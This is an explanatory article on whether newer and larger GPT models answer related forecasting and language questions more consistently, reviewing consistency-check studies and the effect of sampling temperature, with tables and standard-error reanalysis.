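# Whether larger and newer language models answer related questions more consistently, and how temperature matters

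## Logical consistency and sampling temperature explained

People increasingly ask language models, which are programs that predict text, to forecast events. They usually ask one question at a time, so nothing ensures that the answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two questions about a US presidential election. Suppose a model puts the chance that Donald Trump wins at 50% and the chance that someone else wins at 70%. Exactly one of these will happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

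Logical consistency means that a model's answers to related questions could all be true together, and these two forecasts lack it. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how often OpenAI's GPT models contradict themselves. Their results bear on whether newer and larger models do so less often, and on how many of the contradictions come from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

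### Consistency checks

A consistency check is a set of related questions together with a rule that the answers must obey. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the general form. Take some questions x1, …, xn that stand in a relation P, for instance "x2 asks about the opposite of x1". P has to be a relation that guarantees some relation Q among the true answers. A model f is consistent if its own answers satisfy Q too:

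P(x1, …, xn) ⇒ Q(f(x1), …, f(xn))

This works without an answer key. The true answers satisfy Q, so if the model's answers do not, at least one of them is wrong, although the check does not show which one. Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to judge systems whose answers no human can grade. Forecasts about 2035 are an example, since nobody can grade them yet.

The outcome of an event can't prove a 50% forecast wrong. But two forecasts that violate a consistency rule can't both come from one correct view of the evidence. Someone reasoning properly from any evidence would never give Trump a 50% chance and everyone else combined a 70% chance, because the two must add up to 100%.

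The studies of GPT models draw on a small stock of rules:

- Negation: the chances of an event and of its opposite must sum to one. A model that gives 30% to women holding over half of the US Senate in 2035 must give 70% to their holding half or less.
- Paraphrase: two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, for instance two ways of asking whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035.
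- Implication: if one event guarantees another, the other must be at least as likely. A football team with a 50% chance of winning the World Cup has at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.
- Monotonicity over time: some quantities can only move one way. A forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2040 cannot be slower than the forecast for 2025.
- Transitivity: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A question-answering model called Macaw agreed that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, then denied that a sparrow has feet, an example that Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeat in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*.
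- Bayes' rule: Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A), because both sides are the chance that A and B both happen. Say a model gives a party 50% to win the presidency, 40% to win the popular vote, and 75% to win the popular vote if it wins the presidency. The chance of both is then 37.5%, and the model must give the party about 94% to win the presidency if it wins the popular vote.

Transitivity also applies to preferences. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) count it as a violation when a model's pairwise rankings put A above B, B above C and C above A. Many of the other rules also have a yes-or-no version. For negation, the model has to give different answers to a statement and its denial. In another example that Cheng and colleagues repeat, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, failed this test by accepting both that an albatross is an organism and that an albatross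 is not an organism.

When the answers are probabilities, it matters how far the model breaks the rule. For negation, Fluri and colleagues measure the distance between the sum of the two forecasts and one, so the election example is a violation of 0.2. They call anything above 0.2 "strong", which puts that example exactly at their threshold. Paleka and colleagues object that this measure treats very different mistakes alike. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite miss the required sum by 0.1, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%. But a model that forecasts 89% for an event should give its opposite 11%, and 1% is only one eleventh of that.

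Their alternative measures a contradiction by the money that someone could make from it. Imagine a bookmaker who trades one-dollar bets at the model's probabilities. A trader sells the bookmaker a bet on Trump for 50 cents and a bet on everyone else for 70 cents, pays out one dollar whoever wins, and keeps 20 cents. In the version that Paleka and colleagues use, the bookmaker's prices move as the trader bets, which caps the profit, and the largest profit that the trader can guarantee is the size of the violation. For negation this comes to

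−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

where a and b are the two forecasts and the logarithm is the natural one. The pair 50% and 60% scores about 0.010, the election pair about 0.043, and the pair 89% and 1% about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed from 0.01 upwards. They allow that much slack because a forecast can reasonably wobble a little between runs, and an election model that gives a candidate 48% one time and 50% the next is hardly broken.

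A violation proves a mistake only if the questions are related in the way the check assumes. Paraphrases can easily fail this condition. For example, one question in Fluri and colleagues asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, while a supposed paraphrase asks about 100 casualties. Casualties usually include the wounded, so a careful forecaster could give that version a higher probability without contradiction. Fluri and colleagues filtered their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some unsound ones may remain. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had people compare about 1,250 pairs of questions that had already passed automatic filters. The annotators judged 92–98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, to ask exactly the same thing. Different answers might be legitimate for the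 remaining 2–8%, and as a model improves, those pairs will make up a larger share of its measured inconsistencies.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, but it satisfies negation, paraphrase, implication and Bayes' rule. It fails another of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use, which says that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. The product is 25%, but this forecaster would answer 50%. The choice of rules therefore matters, because a low violation rate on two or three of them may only reflect uninformative answers.

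### Consistent, repeatable and correct

Logical consistency is easily confused with repeat agreement and accuracy. Repeat agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, measure it as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, so seven "yes" answers out of ten give 0.7. Accuracy is how often the answers are right.

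The albatross questions show how these can differ. The right answer to "Is an albatross an organism?" is "yes", and the right answer to "Is an albatross not an organism?" is "no". The table shows three imaginary models that each answer both questions many times.

| Answers to the two questions | Repeat agreement | Logical consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and yes, in every run | Perfect | None | One right, one wrong |
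| No and yes, in every run | Perfect | Perfect | Both wrong |
| Yes and no in half the runs, no and yes in the rest | Low | Perfect within each run | Both right in half the runs |

The last row is plausible only if the model sees both questions together. When someone asks them separately, randomness alone can produce violations. If the model in effect tosses a coin for each answer, the two answers are independent, and half of the pairs will contradict each other.

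A model that answers every question in a consistency check correctly cannot violate the logical rule being tested, because the correct answers follow it. But a benchmark usually measures accuracy on only one wording of each question, and a high score guarantees little about other wordings. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 yes-or-no style logic questions and four reworded versions of each, some with the answer reversed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3%.

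That drop is larger than five chances to make an error would produce. If the reworded versions were as easy as the originals and the errors were independent, the model would get all five right about 95% of the time. Its errors came on particular rewordings, mostly double negatives and contrapositives (which turn "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P"). The measure is slightly flawed because it also counts a model as inconsistent when its five answers are all wrong but logically consistent with one another. With base accuracy near 99%, there can have been few such cases.

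Accuracy can also hide inconsistency because it is an average. If a model gets one question right and another wrong, and rewording them reverses both results, its accuracy stays the same. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern across 13 models. Rewording typically changed accuracy by no more than about five points, but up to 23% of individual answers switched between right and wrong.

Papers use these words differently, so it is easy to mistake a result about one property for a result about another. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" for any required relation between a model's answers to related inputs, which includes all the rules listed above. Samanta and colleagues use the same word for repeat agreement. They report that their training method raised self-consistency by as much as 27.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, meaning that the model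 settled on the same answer more often. It may or may not have become less likely to contradict itself across different questions.

### What temperature does

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature, written T, enters where scores become probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

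p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Lowering the temperature T strengthens a model's existing preferences among tokens and raising it weakens them, but the order of the tokens never changes. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "Yes" with 60% probability and "No" with 40% at T = 1, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Dividing every score by T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the odds become 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, which is about 69% against 31%. At T = 0.1 they are about 58 to 1, or 98% against 2%, and as T approaches zero the split approaches 100% and 0%. Above T = 1 the split becomes more even, reaching about 55% to 45% at T = 2.

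The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding (in practice, OpenAI's models still vary a little at this setting). As Samanta and colleagues point out, greedy decoding trivially makes repeat agreement close to perfect. But it doesn't make the answers more logical. A model that leans towards "yes" on both albatross questions will say "yes" to both every time.

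The two-token example describes a model that answers at once. Many of the studies instead let the model write out its reasoning first (chain of thought), so temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that end in it, and lowering the temperature can change which answer is most common. For example, a model might open its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, where the first always leads to "No" and the other two to "Yes". The model then answers "Yes" 60% of the time at T = 1 and about 53% of the time at T = 0.5. At temperature zero, greedy decoding always picks the first opening, so the model always answers "No". A comparison between two temperatures can therefore reflect a change in the model's typical answer as well as a change in how much its answers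 vary.

### Newer, larger, and reasoning for longer

People often call a model "better" without saying whether it is newer, larger, or reasons for longer. A newer model is a later release, usually with different training data and methods. A larger model has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that reasons for longer writes more tokens before it answers, which it can do without any change to its parameters. Any of these differences might affect logical consistency, and only some comparisons between models can separate their effects.

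Longer reasoning is the easiest factor to isolate because an experimenter can hold the model fixed. Gu and Chen ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off and again with reasoning set to high. Fluri and colleagues provide a cleaner case from outside language models. They kept the chess engine Leela unchanged and varied only how many positions it searched before evaluating the board. Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave its evaluation, a number between −1 and 1, roughly unchanged. The evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of cases when Leela searched one position, and in 0.03% when it searched 3,200.

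To isolate the effect of size, a researcher needs models that differ in little else. Families of open models come closest, since their developers publish the parameter counts. Faghih and colleagues, for example, tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

This isn't possible with the GPT models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. GPT-4 was clearly more capable than GPT-3.5. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. But outsiders cannot work out how much of that improvement came from size and how much from data or method. Names such as "mini" suggest a smaller model but don't specify its size.

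Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, describe GPT-4 as a larger model with more training data, and conclude that larger models are unlikely to cure inconsistency. They may well be right about size, but their experiment cannot show it because it compares two products and does not isolate the effect of size. They also suggest that ChatGPT handles negation better than older models because OpenAI trained it on human feedback. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. If it is right, the improvement came from a change in training method, even though it looks like an effect of scale.

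Newer models from developers other than OpenAI also tend to differ from their predecessors in several ways at once, and nobody has fully documented the changes. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 open models on how much their developers disclose about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, disclosure fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. Only two of the 41 models met the standard for reporting the compute used in the final training run. Comparisons within an open family can therefore show what happens when size changes within one generation, but they are less useful for explaining why one generation differs from the next.

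The evidence on GPT models covers the following releases. OpenAI also issues snapshots, which are dated versions that don't change. The last four digits of an early snapshot's name give the month and day.

- March 2023: GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues used the snapshots gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314. Jang and Lukasiewicz used later versions, ChatGPT as of 24 May and GPT-4 as of 20 July.
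- May 2024: GPT-4o, followed in July by the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.
- September 2024: o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which it trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.
- April 2025: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which answer without that long chain of thought, and o4-mini, a later reasoning model. Users cannot set the temperature of o4-mini, so it can take no part in a temperature experiment.
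- 2026: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which let the user choose how much reasoning the model does. Gu and Chen tested them in April.

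## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared at two temperatures

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same sets of related questions, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.5. Their 2023 results are evidence about whether the newer model contradicts itself less often and whether a lower temperature helps.

According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down the two snapshots that Fluri and colleagues used, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on 13 September 2024 and gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026. Nobody can rerun the experiment on the same models, so anyone checking it has to start from the data and code the team published.

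### The questions and the runs

The test has 380 sets of related questions, 1,220 questions in all. The model answered each question separately, without seeing the others in the set. Its instructions were to consider several views and write down intermediate estimates before giving a single number on the last line. They also included one worked example (one-shot prompting). For probabilities, the example question is whether China's carbon emissions will peak before 2030, and the sample answer gives arguments on both sides before a final estimate of 0.9. The monotonicity questions ask for quantities, so their example is an estimate of how many people will have climbed all fourteen 8,000-metre peaks by 2030.

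Fluri and colleagues ran every question three times at temperature 0 and six times at temperature 0.5, then took the median answer to limit the effect of any one stray run. They needed several runs even at temperature 0 because OpenAI's models still vary a little there. They excluded the few responses that ended without a usable number from the median.

The negation questions all resolve in 2025 or later. The models might have already seen the outcomes of earlier questions in training. Nobody could grade these forecasts in 2023, so the experiment cannot show which model forecast better.

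### How each check measures a violation

Each of the four checks uses its own formula to measure the size of a violation from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, f(q) is the median answer to question q. The forecasts in the examples are invented.

- Negation (175 pairs): the violation is |f(q1) + f(q2) − 1|. One pair asks whether anyone who has been frozen for more than a year will be revived or emulated before 2200, and whether no one will. Answers of 30% and 85% add up to 1.15, which is a violation of 0.15.
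- Paraphrase (104 sets of four): each set has a question from Autocast, an existing collection of forecasting questions, and three rewordings that GPT-4 wrote. The violation is the highest answer minus the lowest. If the four wordings get 20%, 25%, 30% and 45%, it is 0.25.
- Monotonicity over time (50 sets of five): each set asks for the same quantity in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The quantities are sports records, numbers of people who have achieved some feat, and running totals such as the new medicines that US regulators have approved. The violation is (1 − ρ)/2. Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts are in exactly the right order and −1 if they are in exactly the reverse order. Forecasts of 9.58, 9.55, 9.56, 9.50 and 9.48 seconds for the men's 100 metres have one neighbouring pair out of order. That makes ρ 0.9 and the violation 0.05.
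- Bayes' rule (51 sets of four): the violation is √|Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) − Pr(B given A) × Pr(A)|. In the earlier example of the presidency and the popular vote, the party's chance of the presidency if it wins the popular vote has to be about 94%. If the model says 80% instead, the two products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. They differ by 0.055, and the square root of that is about 0.23.

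A violation above 0.2 counts as strong on every check, but 0.2 is much easier to reach on some checks than on others. For negation, the two answers have to miss the required sum by more than 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the two products only have to differ by more than 0.04, because of the square root. For example, a model has a strong violation if it answers 59% to one of the conditional questions and 50% to the other three. But the check is lenient when both events are very unlikely. If the model gives each event 4% or less, neither product can exceed 0.04, so no answers to the conditional questions can produce a strong violation.

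The monotonicity scale depends only on the order of the forecasts, not on the size of the errors in seconds. Swapping the first and third forecasts in an otherwise perfect sequence gives exactly 0.2, and only a more jumbled sequence counts as a strong violation. The scale also penalises some forecasts that the rule allows. For example, it is consistent to expect the record to stay at 9.58 seconds until 2036 and fall to 9.55 by 2040, but these forecasts score about 0.15 with the usual way of ranking ties. Ties like these can raise a model's average violation but cannot produce a strong one.

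In their summary of the work, Fluri and colleagues describe how to set equivalent thresholds as an open design decision. A model with a rate of 60% on Bayes' rule and 10% on negation is therefore not necessarily six times worse at Bayes' rule, and it is safer to compare two models on the same check.

### The results

The table gives the share of question sets with a strong violation, followed by the average violation in brackets.

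| Check | GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | GPT-4, temperature 0 | GPT-4, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% (0.34) | 58.9% (0.31) | 10.9% (0.10) | 8.6% (0.10) |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% (0.21) | 22.1% (0.16) | 12.5% (0.13) | 14.4% (0.13) |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% (0.23) | 26.0% (0.14) | 16.0% (0.11) | 12.0% (0.11) |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% (0.28) | 64.7% (0.24) | 58.8% (0.25) | 74.5% (0.23) |

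Fluri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule, and that temperature does not seem to matter much. At equal temperature, GPT-4 has fewer strong violations in seven of the eight comparisons and more in the other, Bayes' rule at temperature 0.5.

The gap is by far the largest on negation, partly because GPT-3.5 produced many extreme violations that GPT-4 did not. When Fluri and colleagues read the responses, they found that GPT-3.5 had sometimes missed the word "not" from the start or otherwise taken the question to be about the opposite event. In other responses, it understood the question and reasoned correctly, but then gave the probability of the wrong event on the last line.

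Misreading a negated question can turn a sensible forecast into a large violation. If a model gives an event 5% and, after misreading the opposite question, answers 5% again, the two add up to 0.10 instead of 1, and the violation is 0.9. If it had given the event 50%, the same mistake would have produced no violation. A misread negation counts as a strong violation whenever the original forecast is below 40% or above 60%.

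These errors are real contradictions, and they would have mattered to anyone relying on GPT-3.5's forecasts. But they come from misreading which event the question is about, which is a narrower failing than having no coherent view of the future. GPT-4 handled the negations correctly and still had strong violations on about one pair in ten, so its contradictions must have had another cause. Fluri and colleagues do not say how many of GPT-3.5's violations were misreadings, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain without them.

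### Why Bayes' rule did not clearly improve

Fluri and colleagues call Bayes' rule their most complex check and suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures in much stronger models. They did not test why GPT-4 had so much trouble with the Bayes' rule check, but its structure suggests an explanation.

A model mainly needs to produce the same estimate twice to pass the negation and paraphrase checks, though for negation it must also subtract that estimate from one. Bayes' rule connects four estimates of different things. In the election example, the model has to estimate how likely a party is to win the popular vote if it wins the presidency, and how likely it is to win the presidency if it wins the popular vote. Each answer can seem sensible on its own, and a person would notice a clash only by calculating the chance that both happen or by checking the four numbers against each other.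 The model can't do this because it receives each question separately.

The low threshold also matters, since fairly small errors in four answers can add up to a strong violation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the average violation, which does not depend on a threshold, also differed little between the models at temperature 0 (0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.25 for GPT-4). The threshold may, however, explain why GPT-4's share of strong violations rose from 58.8% at temperature 0 to 74.5% at temperature 0.5 while its average violation fell from 0.25 to 0.23. Most likely, many of its violations are close to the threshold of 0.2, so small changes push them over it.

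With only 51 sets, a modest improvement could also have gone unnoticed.

### How much could be chance

The paper gives no error bars, so the standard errors below are rough estimates calculated from its percentages and question counts.

Another sample of questions would have given somewhat different percentages, and the standard error estimates how much they would vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a share p among n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two shares, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If there is no real difference, chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty.

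On negation at temperature 0, the standard error is 3.77 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.35 for GPT-4, so the standard error of the difference is 4.44 points. The gap of 41.7 points is about nine times that standard error. The next table shows this calculation for every comparison. A minus sign means strong violations became rarer.

| Change | Negation | Paraphrase | Monotonicity | Bayes' rule |
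|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, at temperature 0 | −9.4 | −3.3 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, at temperature 0.5 | −11.8 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +1.1 |
| Temperature 0 to 0.5, GPT-3.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Temperature 0 to 0.5, GPT-4 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.7 |

GPT-4's improvement on negation is too large to be due to chance. The improvements on paraphrases and monotonicity are about three standard errors at temperature 0 but less than two at temperature 0.5, so they are less certain than the paper's wording suggests. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and some of the monotonicity and Bayes sets. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 might do better on questions it wrote, which could bias the comparison with GPT-3.5 in its favor. They do not list the negation pairs among the questions that GPT-4 helped to write.

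The calculation counts each set once, which matters most for the paraphrases because four wordings of one question are not four independent tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

The formula still slightly understates the uncertainty in samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Allowing for this would weaken the borderline results a little further, but it would make no practical difference to a gap of nine standard errors.

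### What the numbers show about temperature

None of the eight differences between the two temperatures reaches two standard errors, and the two largest are in opposite directions. At the higher temperature, GPT-3.5's strong monotonicity violations fell from 42% to 26%, while GPT-4's strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 74.5%. If the eight comparisons were independent and temperature had no effect, at least one difference this large would appear about half the time.

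That is weak evidence that temperature has no effect. For a check with about 50 sets, the standard error of a temperature shift is around nine points for GPT-3.5, so a real change of 10 or 15 points could easily go undetected. For GPT-4 on negation, the standard error is about three points, so a large effect there is unlikely.

The models answered the same questions at both temperatures, so a paired test would be better than the calculation above, which treats the two percentages as if they came from separate samples. A paired test would compare each set's results at the two temperatures, removing the variation that arises because some questions are hard at any temperature. Miller recommends paired tests whenever two models answer the same questions. If a set's results at the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.5, the two largest shifts would be about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.7.

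The published percentages do not allow this test, because they do not show which sets changed. Both shifts are net changes of eight sets. GPT-3.5 went from 21 strong monotonicity violations to 13, and GPT-4 went from 30 strong Bayes violations to 38. If only eight sets changed, all in the same direction, that would be like eight coin tosses landing the same way up, which happens less than 1% of the time. But if 20 sets changed, 14 in one direction and six in the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The missing detail hardly matters for the negation gap between the models, which stays above six standard errors even on the least favourable assumption about how the answers correlate.

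Fluri and colleagues also used different numbers of runs at the two temperatures, with three at temperature 0 and six at temperature 0.5. A median of six runs is steadier than a median of three, with roughly half the variance if single runs vary equally. The higher temperature made each run more random, but taking the median of more runs offset some of that randomness. A shift between the two conditions could therefore come from the temperature, the number of runs, or both, and no statistical test can separate these effects. To isolate temperature, they would have needed the same number of runs at each setting.

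The extra runs would tend to make temperature 0.5 look better than it is. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5's average violation was lower at 0.5 on all four checks. Someone who asks each question once, as most users do, would not get the benefit of the extra runs.

### Asking the same question four times

Random variation may remain even after taking medians, and it could cause some of the violations regardless of how the questions relate. To check this for paraphrases, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times, word for word, instead of using four different wordings. They kept everything else the same, including the medians and the 0.2 threshold.

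They found that identical questions got median answers more than 20 points apart, a strong violation, in about 6% of the tests. When the wording changed, the rate of strong violations was about 30%. They conclude that randomness accounts for less than 20% of the strong violations. So, at least for GPT-3.5 on paraphrases, most of the strong contradictions came from the change of wording.

The control covers only GPT-3.5 on this one check. GPT-4's rate of strong paraphrase violations was only 12.5% at temperature 0. If GPT-4 also had a 6% violation rate on repeated questions, randomness could account for about half of its violations. But its rate on repeated questions wasn't measured and might be lower or higher, so the 20% figure can't be assumed to apply to GPT-4.

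Monotonicity tests give some evidence on whether run-to-run variation explains GPT-4's contradictions. Fluri and colleagues plotted the spread of six answers for each year in a few sets of questions. In some sets, points chosen from within each year's range could form a sequence that ran in the right direction throughout. In at least one set, no choice of points could do so, which means run-to-run variation cannot explain that contradiction.

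They think even this test is too easy to pass. For example, a model could put the 100-metre record between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. These answers pass because a falling sequence fits within the ranges. But a record can't go back up, so the second range should not extend above 9.55.

Both models tend to round their answers to multiples of 5%, which can produce a violation of up to 0.05 even when the underlying estimates are consistent. That is far too small to explain the strong violations.

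### Telling the models to be consistent

Fluri and colleagues tested whether the models would be consistent if told to be. They tried two sets of instructions, each with a worked example. In the negation prompt, they told the model that this was a consistency test and that it had to write out the opposite question first and make sure its answers to the two questions added up to one. In the paraphrase prompt, they told it to restate the question in a short, standard form and then answer that version.

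Each cell in the table gives the share of sets with strong violations, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.5. The monotonicity check was not repeated with these prompts.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original prompt | 52.6% / 58.9% | 30.8% / 22.1% | 68.6% / 64.7% |
| GPT-3.5, negation prompt | 37.1% / 36.0% | 41.3% / 26.0% | 51.0% / 45.1% |
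| GPT-3.5, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% / 54.3% | 37.5% / 18.3% | 45.1% / 43.1% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% / 8.6% | 12.5% / 14.4% | 58.8% / 74.5% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% / 4.6% | 17.3% / 9.6% | 68.6% / 62.7% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% / 12.6% | 14.4% / 14.4% | 62.7% / 56.9% |

The negation prompt reduced negation violations for both models at both temperatures. For GPT-4 at temperature 0, strong violations fell from 19 pairs to five. With the prompt's explicit instructions, GPT-3.5 still failed on more than a third of the pairs, about three times as many as GPT-4 failed on without them.

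This gain did not extend to paraphrases. At temperature 0, strong paraphrase violations became more common for both models under the negation prompt. More surprisingly, the paraphrase prompt did not reliably reduce paraphrase violations. The restated question may have depended on the original wording, or the model may have reasoned differently each time after restating it. Fluri and colleagues do not claim that their prompts are the best possible, so better instructions might have worked.

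GPT-3.5 is an exception on Bayes' rule. Its rate of strong violations fell by about 18 to 24 points under both prompts, although neither prompt mentions conditional probabilities. Each drop is about two standard errors, and nobody has explained why it happened. GPT-4's rate, by contrast, rose at temperature 0 and fell at temperature 0.5 under both prompts.

The two new prompts also provide two more comparisons between the temperatures. GPT-4's apparent trouble with Bayes' rule at temperature 0.5 now looks like noise, because under both new prompts it violated the rule less often at 0.5 than at 0. GPT-3.5's strong violations on paraphrases were rarer at 0.5 under all three prompts, by 9, 15 and 19 points, and the largest drop is about three standard errors. The three results are not independent, since they use the same questions, but the differences are now hard to attribute to chance.

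The additional runs at temperature 0.5 may be responsible. Miller's warning about lowering the temperature to reduce noise suggests another possibility. If a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions on a true-or-false test, then at temperature 0 it will always get a question right if its chance was above one half and always get it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the random variation within each question but triples the variation between questions. Something similar could happen with paraphrases. If one wording makes a line of reasoning slightly more likely than the alternative and another wording makes it slightly less likely, the model will reason differently for the two wordings at temperature 0. Several runs at a higher temperature would sample both lines of reasoning, so the medians for the two wordings might be closer. Fluri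 and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their design could not separate it from the effect of more runs.

### Bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 at both temperatures on a task unrelated to forecasting. They described criminal suspects and asked the model whether each should get bail. The descriptions came from data that ProPublica, an American news organisation, had collected to investigate bias in COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

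The test used 1,560 suspects, each with five versions that had a worse record and five that had a better one. Each version changed one or two details, such as the seriousness of the charge or the number of earlier convictions, but kept the same age and sex. The rule is that a worse record must never help the suspect. A model breaks it by refusing bail to the original suspect but granting it, or answering "undecided", when the same suspect has an additional crime.

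Earlier studies with these data asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because the actual risk of reoffending might conceivably decrease after some number of past crimes, whereas a bail decision that favors a longer criminal record is harder to defend.

The model was inconsistent on 78 suspects (5.0%) at temperature 0 and on 21 (1.35%) at temperature 0.5. Most of these cases involved an undecided answer. The model switched between yes and no ten times at temperature 0 and twice at temperature 0.5. The rates are probably low because the task is simple. The descriptions differ in only a few details, so a model can follow a simple rule, which is mostly consistent even if it is legally wrong.

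GPT-3.5 was also more consistent at the higher temperature on the bail test, which is much larger than the forecasting tests. The difference is nearly six standard errors by the same rough formula. If Fluri and colleagues again combined more runs at 0.5 than at 0, that could explain part of it. They did not run the bail test on GPT-4, so the results don't show whether the newer model shares the pattern.

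## GPT models since GPT-4

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was clearly more consistent in its forecasts. Jang and Lukasiewicz saw much less improvement when they compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT on ordinary language tasks that same year, and they concluded that larger models were unlikely to fully solve inconsistency. Later studies have tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and several GPT-5 models, but rarely on the same questions.

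### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on pairs of sentences

Jang and Lukasiewicz used four of the seven tasks in BECEL, an existing collection of consistency tests. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The RTE and SNLI tasks are to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The WiC task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

They checked four rules:

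- Paraphrase: the answer must stay the same when someone rewords one of the sentences.
- Negation: if two sentences mean the same, or one follows from the other, the answer must change when someone negates the second sentence.
- Symmetry: the answer must stay the same when the two sentences swap places.
- Transitivity: three answers about three sentences must fit together.

ChatGPT's answers broke the symmetry rule on two sentences about a man who asked police for pizza. It classified them as having the same meaning in one order but not in the opposite order, with the explanation that only one mentioned pepperoni. Its answers broke transitivity on the word "carry". It classified the sense in which airwaves carry sound as the same as the sense in which sound carries over water, and as the same as the sense in which campers carry gear, but it classified the last two uses as different from each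 other.

The table gives the percentage of violations with each of two prompts. Jang and Lukasiewicz took a random sample of 200 items from each test that had more than 1,000.

| Check | Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | MRPC | 9.4 / 10.9 | 16.3 / 11.9 |
| Paraphrase | RTE | 11.3 / 15.3 | 12.5 / 9.7 |
| Paraphrase | SNLI | 20.0 / 16.5 | 19.0 / 23.5 |
| Paraphrase | WiC | 14.3 / 14.3 | 12.9 / 6.4 |
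| Negation | MRPC | 26.0 / 23.0 | 33.5 / 26.5 |
| Negation | RTE | 11.1 / 15.0 | 7.8 / 12.4 |
| Negation | SNLI | 13.0 / 11.0 | 8.5 / 4.5 |
| Symmetry | MRPC | 13.0 / 14.5 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
| Symmetry | RTE | 45.0 / 45.5 | 54.5 / 17.0 |
| Symmetry | SNLI | 5.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 |
| Symmetry | WiC | 20.0 / 23.5 | 6.5 / 9.5 |
| Transitivity | SNLI | 2.1 / 2.6 | 2.3 / 2.9 |
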